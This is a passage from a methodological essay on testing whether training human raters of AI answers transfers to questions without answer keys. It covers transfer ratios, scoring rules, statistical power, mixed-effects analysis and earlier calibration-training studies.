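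If the researchers used only delayed questions and found no difference between the groups, they couldn't tell whether the trained raters had learned nothing or had learned something that didn't carry over. Answer-key questions would help distinguish the two. If the trained raters did better only on those, that would suggest their training hadn't transferred to the delayed questions. If they did better on neither kind, that would suggest the training had failed or the test was too small to detect its effect. If they did better only on the delayed questions, it would probably be luck, though it could also happen if the control raters already knew many of the answers in the key.

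### The transfer ratio

The transfer ratio is the trained group's advantage on delayed questions divided by its advantage on answer-key questions. With the scores above, it is

(0.27 − 0.24) / (0.25 − 0.19) = 0.03 / 0.06 = 0.5.

Half of the measured benefit carried over. A ratio of 1 would mean that all of it carried over, and a ratio of 0 would mean that none did. When the answer-key advantage is positive, a negative ratio means that the trained raters did worse than the control group on the delayed questions.

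Chance in open outcomes can lower the ratio, so a ratio of 0.5 does not necessarily mean that the raters used only half their skill. Calculating a second ratio from discrimination also helps. If the trained group's discrimination was 0.70 on answer-key questions and 0.62 on delayed ones, and the control group's was 0.60 on both, that ratio would be only 0.02 / 0.10 = 0.2. Most of the improvement in the Brier score on delayed questions would then probably have come from better calibration.

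The ratio becomes unreliable when the answer-key advantage is small. *Ratios* (2007), a guide to the statistics of dividing one measurement by another, traces the problem to noisy denominators close to zero. Suppose luck can move the measured answer-key advantage by 0.025 in either direction. If the true advantage is 0.06 on answer-key questions and 0.03 on delayed questions, the true ratio is 0.5, but the measured ratio could be anywhere from 0.35 to 0.86. A weaker course with true advantages of 0.02 and 0.01 would have the same true ratio, but its measured denominator could be anything from −0.005 to 0.045. The ratio would be 0.22 at 0.045, 2 at 0.005, and −2 at −0.005. Luck in the delayed scores would make the ratio even less reliable.

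Researchers can avoid the division by choosing in advance the smallest share of the benefit that would count as useful transfer, such as a quarter. If D is the advantage on delayed questions and K is the advantage on answer-key questions, they then test whether D − K/4 is above zero. In the example, it is 0.03 − 0.015 = 0.015. They should still report D and K separately, and they shouldn't draw conclusions about transfer unless K is clearly above zero, because if the course taught nothing, there is no benefit to transfer.

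### Moving away from the training one step at a time

A single ratio doesn't explain why some of the benefit was lost. *When and where do we apply what we learn?* (2002), a review of a century of research on transfer, identifies nine dimensions along which a new task can differ from the training. The review concludes that estimating one overall effect for transfer to distant tasks is misguided. For raters, it makes more sense to change one dimension at a time.

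Suppose the course used yes-or-no questions about retailers' past profits. The test could include the following sets, shown with invented results.

| Set | Example | Trained group's advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Same kind as the training | Other retailers, a past quarter, yes or no | 0.06 |
| New subject | Past drug trials, yes or no | 0.05 |
| New format | Other retailers, a past quarter, five possible ranges | 0.06 |
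| No key | Other retailers, the quarter just ended, yes or no | 0.03 |
| Longer wait | Other retailers, a quarter that ends in five months, yes or no | 0.02 |

The largest drop here comes from removing the key, which would be surprising. Raters never see the key during the test, and judging last quarter's profit should take about the same skill as judging the profit of a year earlier. The likely explanations are that raters remembered past results, picked up hints from which past questions were chosen, or tried less hard when they thought nobody could check their answers. Any of these would cast more doubt on the answer-key test than on the course.

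A large drop on the drug trials would suggest that the course had taught facts about shops and their accounts rather than how to judge an argument. A drop with the new format might mean that raters had learned habits suited to yes-or-no questions. However, guessing earns a different Brier score when there are five ranges, so the trained raters' advantages in the two formats are not strictly comparable. The set with the longer wait should be compared with the set without a key, since neither has a key. Even in that comparison, part of any drop may be due to chance, because the longer wait means raters are predicting an undecided outcome instead of a sealed answer.

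Two changes that are harmless separately might do harm together, so a large study could add a set of questions that makes all the changes at once. Each extra set needs enough questions to give a clear result, and the calculation is in a later section. A small study should probably keep only three sets: one with the original kind of question, one on the new subject, and one without an answer key.

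### Raters who expect to be scored

People may work harder when they know that someone will check their judgements, and this could distort the comparison. The course might make accuracy seem more important to trained raters than to the control group. Both groups might also put more effort into questions they expect to be checked soon. If so, trained raters might not bother to apply their training to the delayed questions, and the result would look like failed transfer.

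Experiments in schools suggest that delaying a reward weakens its effect. In *The Behavioralist Goes to School*, Levitt, List and colleagues (2016) offered rewards for improved scores on low-stakes tests, in experiments with more than 5,700 students in and around Chicago. Large rewards given immediately after the test raised scores by about a tenth of a standard deviation (a measure of how widely scores vary between students). The same rewards had no effect when given a month later. Adults who rate answers for a living may be more patient, but a bonus that depends on company accounts due several weeks later might motivate them very little.

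The researchers should therefore pay for both kinds of question in the same way and on the same date. A prompt, adequate flat fee for careful work seems a safer incentive than a large bonus at the end.

How well raters judge may also depend on what they are held accountable for. *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance* (2011) compared people who had to account for how they reached their judgements with people who had to account for the results. Across three studies, those accountable for their process judged better on simple tasks, but not on more complex ones. Judging a long AI argument is presumably closer to the complex tasks, so asking raters to justify their judgements may not help much. A chapter in the National Academies' *Intelligence Analysis* (2011) likewise warns that accountability is no panacea for intelligence analysts and recommends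 carefully controlled field trials. In a test of training, giving both groups the same instructions matters more than giving them ideal ones.

Training can also fail unless something reminds people to use it. According to Sellier and colleagues, early courses on avoiding bias often failed to help with new kinds of problem unless the training was extensive or people knew that they were being tested. Their own test avoided such reminders by giving students a business case in an ordinary class, with different teachers and no mention of the training game. The students had to decide whether to enter a car race when the data, read properly, showed that the engine would almost certainly fail. Of the trained students, 58.8% made the worse choice and entered, compared with 72.2% of the untrained.

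Raters could likewise see the test questions during ordinary rating sessions, having agreed beforehand that researchers may study some of their work. To measure the effect of expecting a score, the researchers could tell a random half of each group, just before the session, that their judgements will be scored. Similarly, Levitt and colleagues announced their rewards immediately before the test so that students had no time to learn anything and any improvement had to come from effort. If the trained raters beat the control group only in the half that heard the announcement, the course may do little for everyday work.

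### Mixing in questions that never resolve

The ratings that matter most will concern questions that never resolve, and raters may treat these questions differently if they can recognise them. Liu, Gordon and colleagues (2020) faced a related problem in *Replication Markets*, when they asked people to predict whether about 3,000 published social science findings would hold up if other scientists tested them again. Only about 250 were due to be retested, and the researchers worried that participants would guess which ones and neglect the rest.

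Their solution, for markets where people bet on the results, was to give every finding some chance of selection and divide the payoff by that chance. If a good prediction is worth £1 and one finding in twelve is selected, a good prediction pays £12 if its finding is selected and nothing otherwise. Each good prediction is still worth £1 on average, so bettors have reason to take all their predictions equally seriously.

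This can't work in quite the same way for never-resolving questions, because they have no chance of being checked. But the researchers can make it impossible for raters to tell which questions those are. If half the questions in the pool will resolve and nothing distinguishes them from the rest, then as far as a rater knows, each has a one-in-two chance of resolving. Doubling the bonus on the half that resolve then has the same effect as in the market.

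Disguising the questions takes some ingenuity, since raters would easily recognise the earlier example of the retailer that might have bought its shops. A better question is "Would this furniture chain have sold more sofas last autumn if it had offered free delivery?" For most chains, nobody will ever know. But one chain may have tried free delivery in a random half of its shops and not yet released the results. The question has a sealed answer for that chain but never resolves for a similar one, and raters can't tell the difference if they don't know which chain ran the trial. The researchers should tell them truthfully that only some of their judgements will be scored.

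A mixed pool of this kind can show whether raters spend as long on the questions that never resolve as on those that do, open as many documents and give similar probabilities, but not whether they are right about the questions that never resolve. It also needs enough questions that do resolve to measure accuracy. *Large-scale human predictions of the replicability of published social and behavioural science papers* reported how well people had predicted results for the same collection of 3,000 papers, but could check accuracy against only 37 repeat studies.

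### Feedback, dropout and fading skills

After the training ends, raters should get no feedback until they have made their last judgement. A rater who learns after one session that the well-referenced answers were mostly wrong will be more suspicious of references in the next session. The later scores would then reflect the feedback as well as the training. Bonus payments can also reveal scores, so raters should receive them only at the end.

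This makes it somewhat harder to keep people interested. Liu and colleagues feared that a year's wait for results would discourage participants, so they awarded monthly prizes based on a statistical estimate of accuracy that did not need the true answers. Participation rose, though they don't describe a comparison group without prizes. In a test of training, raters could learn from such prizes how they were doing. A fixed payment for attending each session avoids this.

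Raters who lose interest while waiting for the answers don't affect the comparison if their judgements are already locked, but those who leave before judging can. Of the 508 eligible people who signed up for the first round of Liu and colleagues' project, only 218 traded in the markets. If similar numbers leave both groups for similar reasons, the study mainly loses precision. But a demanding course might cause weaker raters to quit who would have stayed for the control task, which would make the training look more effective than it was.

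Suppose each group has 100 raters with an average Brier score of 0.25, and the course teaches nothing. If the 20 worst raters in the trained group, who average 0.35, drop out, the remaining 80 will average 0.225, and the course will seem to have improved scores by 0.025. The researchers should therefore invite everyone to the rating session, including those who dropped out, and analyse them in the group to which the lottery assigned them. If some still don't come, the researchers can recalculate the result assuming the missing raters would have done badly.

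Skills may also fade. In Sellier and colleagues' study, 56.8% of students who had trained up to 11 days earlier made the worse choice, compared with 63.2% of those who had trained 43 to 52 days earlier. The difference was not statistically significant, but the second group had only 57 students, so the benefit might have lasted in full or disappeared.

A study can measure how the effect of training fades better by varying the date of the training than by varying the date of the test. For the session on 22 February 2027, one randomly chosen group could take the course in mid-December and another in mid-February. Both groups and the control group would then judge the same questions on the same day, with the same news available. A later test could extend the gap after training to six months or a year.

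### Registering the analysis

With several groups, sets of questions and measures of accuracy, the researchers could easily find a comparison that makes the course look good. They can prevent this by posting a dated plan in a public registry before the rating session. The plan should specify the main comparison, the score it uses and the smallest transfer that would count as useful. It should also set rules for handling dropouts and annulled questions, and for excluding careless raters.

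The researchers already have the answers to half the questions, so they should register the plan before they see any ratings. They can't see the answers to the delayed half until at least March, when the first retailers report. Until then, they can run the whole analysis on the real ratings with made-up outcomes, which should expose mistakes in the code.

The researchers can also score the answer-key questions immediately. If the trained group has no clear advantage on those, the researchers will know in February that they can't learn much about transfer from the delayed answers. They should specify in the plan what they will report in that case, because by March they will be tempted to treat any chance difference on the delayed questions as a success.

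## Scoring the ratings and deciding how many questions are needed

Before registering their plan, the researchers have to decide what raters will report about each AI answer and how many questions to ask. Choosing the number of questions is usually harder, because even with a hundred questions, luck in the outcomes can hide a real difference between the groups.

### Probabilities, choices and marks

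So far, raters in the test have given a probability that the AI's answer is correct, which records both which way they lean and how strongly. Raters may need some practice with probabilities, and the researchers need a scoring rule that rewards honesty. Metaculus gives an example of a rule that doesn't, in which forecasters score whatever probability they gave to the actual result. Someone who knows that a fair die has a 17% chance of landing on six would average 0.72 by saying 17% and 0.80 by saying 5%.

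A scoring rule is proper if raters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The Brier score and the log score are both proper. The log score is the logarithm of the probability given to the actual result, so a rater who gives 0% to an answer that proves right scores minus infinity. One careless rating could therefore decide the whole comparison, so the Brier score seems safer for the main analysis.

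Even a proper score can encourage dishonesty if it decides who wins a prize. *Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes football prediction tournaments in a university mathematics department. MacKay was leading one of them with a few games to go, and submitted more cautious probabilities than the calculated ones to protect the lead. Players just behind a leader have an incentive to gamble instead. A prize for the best rater could likewise lead raters to report probabilities that are more cautious or more extreme than they believe.

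Raters could instead choose between two AI answers. If one answer says that a retailer's profit rose by more than 4% and the other says it didn't, exactly one will prove right. The score is the share of correct choices. General caution can't improve this score, since trusting both answers less doesn't change which one the rater prefers. But a rater who is 51% sure gets the same credit as one who is 99% sure, so the researchers learn nothing about calibration. They also can't tell whether the rater noticed that both arguments were bad.

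Asking how confident raters are in their choice would restore some of this information, but it makes discrimination harder to measure. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, give the example of a doctor who predicts the sex of babies. A well-calibrated doctor who sometimes gives a 75% chance of a boy and sometimes 25% can partly tell boys from girls. If the doctor has to name a sex and state a confidence instead, the stated confidence is always 75%, and the doctor appears to have no discrimination. Asking for the probability that a particular AI answer is correct avoids this problem, because whether the AI is right doesn't depend on what the rater chose.

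Marks for quality, say from 1 to 7, are closer to ordinary rating work. When the outcomes arrive, the researchers can check how often right answers got higher marks than wrong ones. But a mark of 6 isn't a probability, and it may partly reflect how clearly the answer is written. To turn marks into probabilities, the researchers would have to measure how often answers with each mark were right, using different questions from the ones they are scoring. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) similarly compared the quality of forecasters' written reasoning with their accuracy. It combined 60 scores into a single measure of quality, using a statistical method that drops scores that add little.

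Probabilities seem the best choice for the main analysis. Raters could also give each answer their usual mark, which would show whether any improvement also appears in the ratings that developers collect. A later section covers ways to check marks without outcomes.

### Luck and outcome bias

An AI answer with a true chance q of being right earns a rater who says p a Brier score of (1 − p)² if it proves right and p² if it proves wrong. Averaging these gives the formula from earlier:

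q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Suppose q is 70%. A rater who says 90% has an expected score of 0.04 + 0.21 = 0.25, which is worse than the 0.21 of a perfect judge, who says 70%. But the rater still gets the better score on the 70% of such questions where the answer proves right, scoring 0.01 to the perfect judge's 0.09. The perfect judge does better only when the answer proves wrong, scoring 0.49 to the rater's 0.81.

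If a rater gives an answer a 70% chance of being right and it proves wrong, the rater hasn't necessarily made a mistake. Answers with a 70% chance of being right are wrong three times in ten, and those with a 40% chance are wrong six times in ten. A single wrong answer is therefore only twice as likely if the true chance was 40%, which would make the rater badly overconfident, as it is if the rating was exactly right. Twenty such judgements are more informative, because if the true chance was 70% each time and the questions were unrelated, ten or fewer of the answers would prove right only about 5% of the time.

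Small errors take many more questions to detect. MacKay compares a forecaster who always says 60% with one who correctly says 50%. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster still has a 16% chance of being ahead, and after 400 questions a 2% chance. MacKay won the department's 2010 World Cup forecasting tournament by 0.002 over 64 matches, against a colleague who had copied the bookmakers' odds. MacKay concludes that the win was probably luck.

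People find it hard to ignore an outcome once they know it. In *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988), 20 students rated medical decisions on a scale from −3 (inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician decided to operate on a man with a heart condition, knowing that 8% of patients die from the operation. The students rated this decision 0.85 on average when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that it had failed. They had all the information the physician had, so the result shouldn't have changed their ratings.

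That earlier study was small, but *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality* (Aiyer, Kam and colleagues, 2023) repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom saw only one outcome. The gap in ratings between success and failure was 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations, depending on who had made the decision. It was still 0.64 among people who said the outcome should not count.

Baron and Hershey accept that an outcome can be useful evidence when the judge doesn't know what the decision-maker knew. In the test of raters, though, everyone has the same documents. Any experts who assess the raters' written reasons should do so before the answers arrive. Otherwise they may well find flaws in the reasoning behind every 70% prediction that didn't come true.

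### Separating calibration from discrimination

The researchers can split the Brier score for a set of questions into three parts. Let f be the share of AI answers that prove right. Then

Brier score = f(1 − f) + calibration error − discrimination.

To find the calibration error, the researchers group the answers to which a rater gave the same probability. For each group, they square the gap between that probability and the share of answers that proved right, then average the squared gaps over all the answers. They calculate the discrimination term the same way, but use the gap between each group's share of right answers and f. This term is on a different scale from the AUC described earlier.

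The invented results below are for 100 AI answers, 60 of which turn out to be right. Each rater gives a high probability to half of the answers and a lower one to the rest.

| | Untrained | After a course on caution | After a course on spotting errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to the favoured 50 | 95% | 85% | 95% |
| Share of these that prove right | 70% | 70% | 80% |
| Probability given to the other 50 | 65% | 55% | 65% |
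| Share of these that prove right | 50% | 50% | 40% |
| Calibration error | 0.0425 | 0.0125 | 0.0425 |
| Discrimination term | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| AUC | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.71 |
| Brier score | 0.2725 | 0.2425 | 0.2425 |

Both courses improve the Brier score by exactly 0.03. But the course on caution only taught the rater to take ten points off every probability, so the rater still favours the same answers. A developer who used these ratings to choose between answers would make the same choices as before the course.

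Real training can have either effect. Stone and Opel showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked for the probability that each came from the later of two periods. One group then received a graph of their own calibration and a few minutes of individual advice, mostly to avoid extreme probabilities. A second group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a control group had no training. When the students judged a second set of slides, the first group's overconfidence on hard slides fell from 19 percentage points to 11, but their accuracy barely rose, from 56% to 58%. The lecture raised accuracy on hard slides from 57% to 71% but left overconfidence at about 18 points. On easy slides, the lecture group's overconfidence rose from 4 points to 11. Both groups' Brier scores on the hard slides improved.

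Feedback doesn't always improve calibration either. In an experiment on eyewitness memory and general knowledge, Bornstein and Zickafoose told participants they were overconfident. They became less confident, but their calibration and discrimination didn't improve.

A course that mostly shows raters their mistakes might therefore only make them cautious. The researchers should report both parts of the score, but they need plenty of judgements at each probability. According to *A bias-corrected decomposition of the Brier score*, the standard calculation overestimates calibration error. If a perfectly calibrated rater says 70% ten times, the squared gap between that probability and the observed frequency will average 0.021 through luck alone, which is more than the whole calibration error after the course on caution. Stone and Opel note that using more distinct probabilities can also raise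 the discrimination term without any real gain. Giving all raters the same short list of probabilities to choose from helps.

### How many questions the test needs

Suppose every AI answer has a 70% chance of being right, untrained raters always say 90%, and trained raters always say 70%. When an answer proves right, the trained raters do worse by 0.08, and when it proves wrong, they do better by 0.32. Their average advantage is

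0.7 × (−0.08) + 0.3 × 0.32 = 0.04.

The standard deviation of the advantage from question to question is 0.4 × √(0.7 × 0.3) = 0.183, more than four times the average. Researchers usually want 80% power at the 5% level. This means that they would detect a real advantage of the expected size four times in five, and would report a difference that doesn't exist only one time in twenty. The standard formula gives

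number of questions = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.183 / 0.04)² ≈ 165,

where 1.96 comes from the 5% level and 0.84 from the 80% power. With 25 questions, the number of drug trials in the oncologists' study described earlier, the power would be only about 19%.

In the example above, training improves only calibration, but detecting a gain in discrimination requires about as many questions. Suppose half the AI answers have an 80% chance of being right and half have a 40% chance. Trained raters can tell which are which, and untrained raters give every answer 60%. The average advantage is again 0.04, and the test needs about 157 questions.

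Smaller effects take many more questions to detect. If the untrained raters say 80% instead of 90%, the advantage falls to 0.01 and the test needs about 660 questions. The invented results in the previous section showed an advantage of 0.03 on delayed questions. Detecting that would take about 290 questions if the standard deviation were still 0.183.

Measuring how much of a benefit transferred is even harder. With those same results, a study would need about 1,250 questions of each kind to show that at least a quarter of the answer-key advantage transferred. Extra answer-key questions are easy to add but would hardly help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the delayed questions. Most studies can probably only test whether the trained group has any advantage on delayed questions and roughly estimate the share that transferred.

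The researchers can check the precision of their test before the answers arrive. MacKay shows that if δ is the root-mean-square difference between two forecasters' probabilities, the standard deviation of the gap between their average Brier scores over n independent questions is at most δ/√n. If the two groups' average probabilities differ by 0.2 on 165 questions, the limit is 0.016. The researchers could calculate this limit on the evening of the February rating session and, if it is too high, arrange a second session with new questions.

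### Why more raters cannot replace more questions

Recruiting raters is often easier than writing good questions, but adding raters can't substitute for adding questions. If a thousand people answer questions about forty retailers, all their scores depend on the same forty outcomes. If more of the AI's answers than usual happen to turn out wrong, every cautious rater scores better, and averaging over more raters doesn't remove that luck.

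Suppose there are m raters in each group and all of them judge the same n questions. Raters in the same group differ in their average scores with a standard deviation of 0.05, and each single judgement has a further random variation of 0.2. The variance of the measured advantage is then

0.183²/n + 2 × 0.05²/m + 2 × 0.2²/(mn).

The first term doesn't contain m, so adding raters can't reduce it. The table gives the resulting power to detect an advantage of 0.04.

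| Raters in each group | 40 questions | 165 questions | 400 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 21% | 45% | 58% |
| 100 | 26% | 70% | 93% |
| 1,000 | 28% | 79% | 99% |

With 40 questions, no number of raters could raise the power above about 28%. The number of raters still matters, because 165 questions would give 80% power only with enough raters to average out their differences. Twenty raters in each group would be too few even with 400 questions.

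Judd, Westfall and Kenny (2017) suspect in *Experiments with More Than One Random Factor* that many psychologists overlook this limit. They cite a research area where the average study had 80 participants but only 12 items for them to judge. With so few items, a single item can change the result, as happened in a six-question study of an AI assistant described in a later section.

When raters have time for only a few questions each, Judd and colleagues recommend giving different raters different questions. Suppose there are 100 trained and 100 untrained raters, and each can judge 40 answers. If everyone judges the same 40, the power is 26%. If the researchers instead write 400 questions, divide them into ten sets, and give each set to ten trained and ten untrained raters, the power rises to about 90%. The raters do no extra work, but someone has to write and settle ten times as many questions.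 Bosse and colleagues' expert needed 13 minutes per question, and at that rate settling 400 would take about 87 hours.

When raters answer different questions, some may also get harder ones than others. *Measuring Forecasting Skill from Text* (2020) studied a site where forecasters choose their own questions and could look good by choosing easy ones, so it compared each person's score with the average score on the same question. Giving raters random sets of questions prevents them from choosing easy ones, and the statistical model described below adjusts for the remaining differences in difficulty.

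### Questions that depend on the same events

All these figures assume the questions are independent, but a general fall in shopping could affect many of the retailers at once.

For groups of g related questions, the required number grows by a factor called the design effect,

1 + (g − 1)r,

where r is the correlation within a group. The correlation that matters here is between the trained raters' advantages on different questions. With groups of five and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the 165 questions become 363. If the researchers kept to 165, they would have only as much information as 75 independent questions provide.

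A weak correlation among all the questions can reduce the information they provide more than a strong correlation within small groups. Suppose every retailer's result depends a little on the world economy, so that any two questions have a correlation of 0.1. Then 200 questions are equivalent to fewer than ten independent ones, and adding more questions from the same quarter could never raise that number above ten. Spreading the questions over several quarters works much better. If the quarters were unrelated, four quarters of 100 questions each would be equivalent to about 37 independent questions, compared with just under ten for 400 questions from a single quarter.

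The correlation may be lower if the AI predicts a strong quarter for some retailers and a weak one for others, since a slump would then make some of its answers right and others wrong. The researchers can roughly estimate the correlation by using answer-key questions about several past quarters to check whether the trained raters' advantage rises and falls together across retailers.

### Analysing the ratings and reporting a null result

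The analysis should treat both the raters and the questions as samples from larger populations, because the researchers want a conclusion that would hold for other raters and other questions. Statisticians call these random effects. For each judgement, the model is

Brier score = overall average + effect of training + rater + question + question's own response to training + remaining error.

The rater term allows some people to be better than others, and the question term allows some questions to be harder. The question's own response to training captures the luck that extra raters can't remove, since caution helps on some questions and hurts on others. Judd and colleagues give this model for experiments in which each participant is in only one group but both groups judge the same items. In the statistical software R, the command is

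lmer(brier ~ group + (1 | rater) + (group | question)).

If the researchers code the groups as 1 and −1, the estimated effect of training is half the difference between the groups. If some questions are related, they should also add the term (group | cluster), where a cluster is a set such as all the furniture chains in one country.

A common shortcut is to average each rater's scores and compare the two groups' averages with an ordinary t-test. This treats the questions used as the only ones that matter, which can produce false discoveries. Suppose the AI's answers each have an 80% chance of being right, untrained raters say 90%, and trained raters say 70%. Both are off by ten points, so neither group is better. With 100 raters in each group, 40 questions, and the variation between raters assumed earlier, the t-test would still give a significant difference about 54% of the time, instead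 of the intended 5%.

The model assumes the random effects follow a bell curve, but the trained group's advantage on a question may take only a few values, such as −0.08 and 0.32. The researchers can check the result by repeatedly drawing random samples of the questions (or of whole clusters, if the questions are related) and recalculating the advantage each time.

If the result isn't statistically significant, the researchers shouldn't write that there was "no transfer". Suppose the trained group does better by 0.01 on 165 independent delayed questions, with enough raters that differences between them hardly matter. The 95% interval for the advantage then runs from about −0.018 to 0.038, so the training may have done slight harm or produced nearly all of the 0.04 improvement the researchers hoped for.

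A more useful report compares the interval with the smallest benefit that the researchers said in advance would matter. In the earlier example, that was a quarter of the answer-key advantage, or 0.015. An interval from −0.018 to 0.038 leaves open whether the benefit is that large. With an interval from −0.010 to 0.012, the researchers could say that any benefit on questions like these was probably too small to be useful. Getting an interval that narrow would take about 1,070 independent questions.

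## What trained judges have achieved on new and unresolved questions

The calculations in the previous section mostly assumed that training would improve the Brier score on delayed questions by 0.04. Nobody seems to have measured this improvement for raters of AI output. But psychologists have trained students, intelligence analysts, cancer specialists and amateur forecasters to judge probabilities, and tested them on new questions. People usually improved at the kind of question they had practised, but results on other kinds were mixed. The most consistent improvement on unresolved questions came from a series of forecasting tournaments. It was smaller than 0.04, and it followed a short course in general principles rather than practice with an answer key.

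### Practice with known answers

Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Training for calibration*, gave volunteers 11 sessions of 200 probability judgements, each followed by detailed feedback. The volunteers improved a lot, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. The improvement carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. A second experiment with only three sessions produced the same pattern. About a third of the volunteers already used probabilities quite appropriately on some tasks before training.

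Such fast learning suggests that people picked up a simple adjustment, such as lowering every probability by ten percentage points. Learning to tell good answers from bad would presumably take more than one session.

A follow-up, *How well do probability experts assess probabilities?* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980), supports this reading. Fifteen of the trained volunteers came back between three months and a year later and answered 500 two-choice questions, such as which of two cities has more people. The untrained comparison group was overconfident by 5.7 percentage points on average, while the trained volunteers were underconfident by 2.9 points and had the best calibration of anyone tested. Eight people who knew the research on overconfidence, including Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, overcorrected and were underconfident by 6.8 points.

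Lichtenstein and Fischhoff suspected that the trained volunteers might simply have been lucky. The volunteers got about two thirds of these questions right, almost the same share as in their last round of training, so the level of confidence they had learned happened to fit. To check this, the researchers split the questions into easy and hard halves and calculated

sensitivity = rise in average confidence from hard to easy questions / rise in accuracy from hard to easy questions.

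A person scores 1 if their confidence rises as much as their accuracy. The trained volunteers averaged 0.30, no better than the untrained group's 0.37. If a trained volunteer's accuracy rose by 20 points on easier questions, their confidence would typically rise by only 6.

Raters could have the same problem. A course based on one AI system's answers might teach them a level of trust that suits that system, and they might apply it to a better system or an easier subject. The group that knew the research did better on this measure, at 0.60, so the weakness may not be permanent.

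### One experiment with two verdicts

Babadimas, Boras and colleagues (2019), in *Transferability of calibration training between knowledge domains*, tested whether training on general knowledge helps people in their own field. Fifty-four current and recent petroleum students answered numerical questions, such as how many countries the Nile crosses, by giving a range they were 80% sure contained the answer. The researchers then sent 25 of them a document showing how overconfident they had been and how to improve, mainly by giving wider ranges. Everyone answered more general-knowledge questions and a set about petroleum engineering.

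Before the feedback, the trained students' ranges contained the right answer 42% of the time. Afterwards, they did so 59% of the time on general knowledge, which the students had practised, and 50% of the time on petroleum engineering, their own field. The students had gained 17 points on general knowledge and 8 on petroleum engineering, so about half of the benefit seemed to have transferred to their own field.

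But the control students, who had received no feedback, did at least as well on the petroleum questions. By that comparison, the training had not transferred, and the transfer ratio was about zero instead of about a half.

The comparison with the control group is probably the better guide to the effect of training, because a before-and-after comparison also includes the effect of any difference between the two sets of questions. Babadimas and colleagues argue that the sets were equally hard, since the control students' scores didn't differ significantly between them. With only 29 control students, though, they could easily have missed a difference of several points.

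The control group had flaws too. The researchers divided the students to give the two groups similar initial calibration, but the trained group started slightly lower, which may have hidden a small benefit. They also moved two students who had failed a quiz on the feedback into the control group, which probably made the trained group look a little better because it lost people who hadn't read the material. And 72% of the control group had previously taken a course that taught calibration, compared with 40% of the trained group, although earlier teaching didn't seem to affect scores. Babadimas and colleagues conclude only that any transfer was incomplete.

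They suggest that the students did not recognise that the two tasks had the same structure. Both asked for 80% ranges, but petroleum students may think about petroleum differently from how they think about the Nile, so it may not have occurred to them to widen their ranges. Psychologists have found the same problem with puzzles, where people who have just learned a solution often do not notice that it also solves a puzzle on a different subject.

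If this explanation is right, trained raters should do better when told, just before the delayed questions, that the course applies to these questions too. Researchers could test this by giving that hint to a random half of the trained raters. If only those raters beat the control group, the others had presumably learned the skill but not thought to use it. Half the control group would also need a hint, worded to make sense to them (such as "remember what you noticed in the practice answers"), because any reminder might make people more careful.

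Practising on several subjects might also help. Babadimas and colleagues cite older experiments in which people who trained on a variety of tasks became moderately better calibrated on others. A course for raters could mix company accounts, drug trials and court cases, but leave out the subject they will be tested on.

### Learning to be less confident

Failure to see the connection can't easily explain Kelly and Mandel's results in *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. They gave 70 Canadian intelligence analysts a commercial online course lasting three or four hours, with practice on general-knowledge questions in two formats. The test used the same formats. In one, the analysts judged whether statements comparing two cities' populations were true, and said how confident they were. In the other, they gave ranges that they were 90% sure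 contained a city's population.

The analysts' ranges had been much too narrow, and the course improved them considerably. But the analysts were already underconfident on the true-or-false statements, and the course made them more so. Averaged over the tests before and after the course, they were right about 78% of the time on these statements but only about 66% confident. Kelly and Mandel point out that the course would have looked highly effective if they had tested only the ranges, and harmful if they had tested only the statements.

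The simplest explanation is that the course made people less confident about everything. Its examples and warnings were mostly about overconfidence, and it taught the analysts to start with extremely wide ranges. It also had them imagine that their answer was wrong and explain why, which is likely to lower anyone's confidence, even if they are already too cautious.

There was no control group, so some of the change could have come from taking a similar test a second time. Kelly and Mandel also checked whether the analysts who improved most on one task improved most on the other, as one might expect if the course had made them better at judging their own knowledge. They found no such link, but this is fairly weak evidence, because each test had only 20 questions in each format and an individual's change in score would have been largely noise.

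Feedback can have a similar effect on doctors. In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, medical specialists searched images for blast cells, a kind of immature blood cell. Those who started with feedback became more reluctant to report blast cells while the feedback lasted. Across all the specialists, accuracy was 80.1% with feedback and 79.3% without.

For raters, greater caution could help with one AI system and do harm with the next. Suppose the course uses answers from a system that is right 60% of the time. Untrained raters give every answer an 80% chance of being right, and trained raters have learned to say 60%. The expected Brier scores are

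- untrained: (0.8 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.28
- trained: (0.6 − 0.6)² + 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24.

If the developer then releases a system that is right 90% of the time and the raters don't adjust, the scores become

- untrained: (0.8 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.10
- trained: (0.6 − 0.9)² + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18.

An advantage of 0.04 has become a disadvantage of 0.08, although neither group has changed its behaviour. AI systems improve quickly enough for this to be a real danger, especially if the course uses unusually hard questions on which the AI often fails.

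Researchers can check for this before any delayed answers arrive by adding two sets of questions with known answers, one that the AI usually got right and one that it usually got wrong. If the trained group does worse on the first set and better on the second, the course has mostly taught caution. A good score on the delayed questions may then only mean that the AI did badly on them.

### Cancer specialists and ongoing trials

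*The impact of feedback training on prediction of cancer clinical trial results* (Doussau, Kane and colleagues, 2023) is the closest existing study to the proposed test. The researchers randomly assigned 148 specialists in breast cancer, leukaemia and lymphoma to a short training module or to none. In the module, the specialists predicted the results of five recently completed trials and learned how accurate they had been. Both groups then predicted whether ongoing trials would meet their main goal. When the results came in, the researchers scored 1,217 forecasts about 25 trials.

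The training made no clear difference.

| | No module | Module |
|---|---|---|
| Brier score | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Discrimination (AUC) | 0.70 | 0.73 |
| Calibration index (lower is better) | 0.01 | 0.01 |

The p-value for the difference in Brier scores was 0.51, so a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the module did nothing. The 95% interval for the benefit, calculated from that p-value, runs very roughly from −0.02 to 0.04. The study makes a large benefit unlikely but can't rule out a modest one, because a test with only 25 trials has little power.

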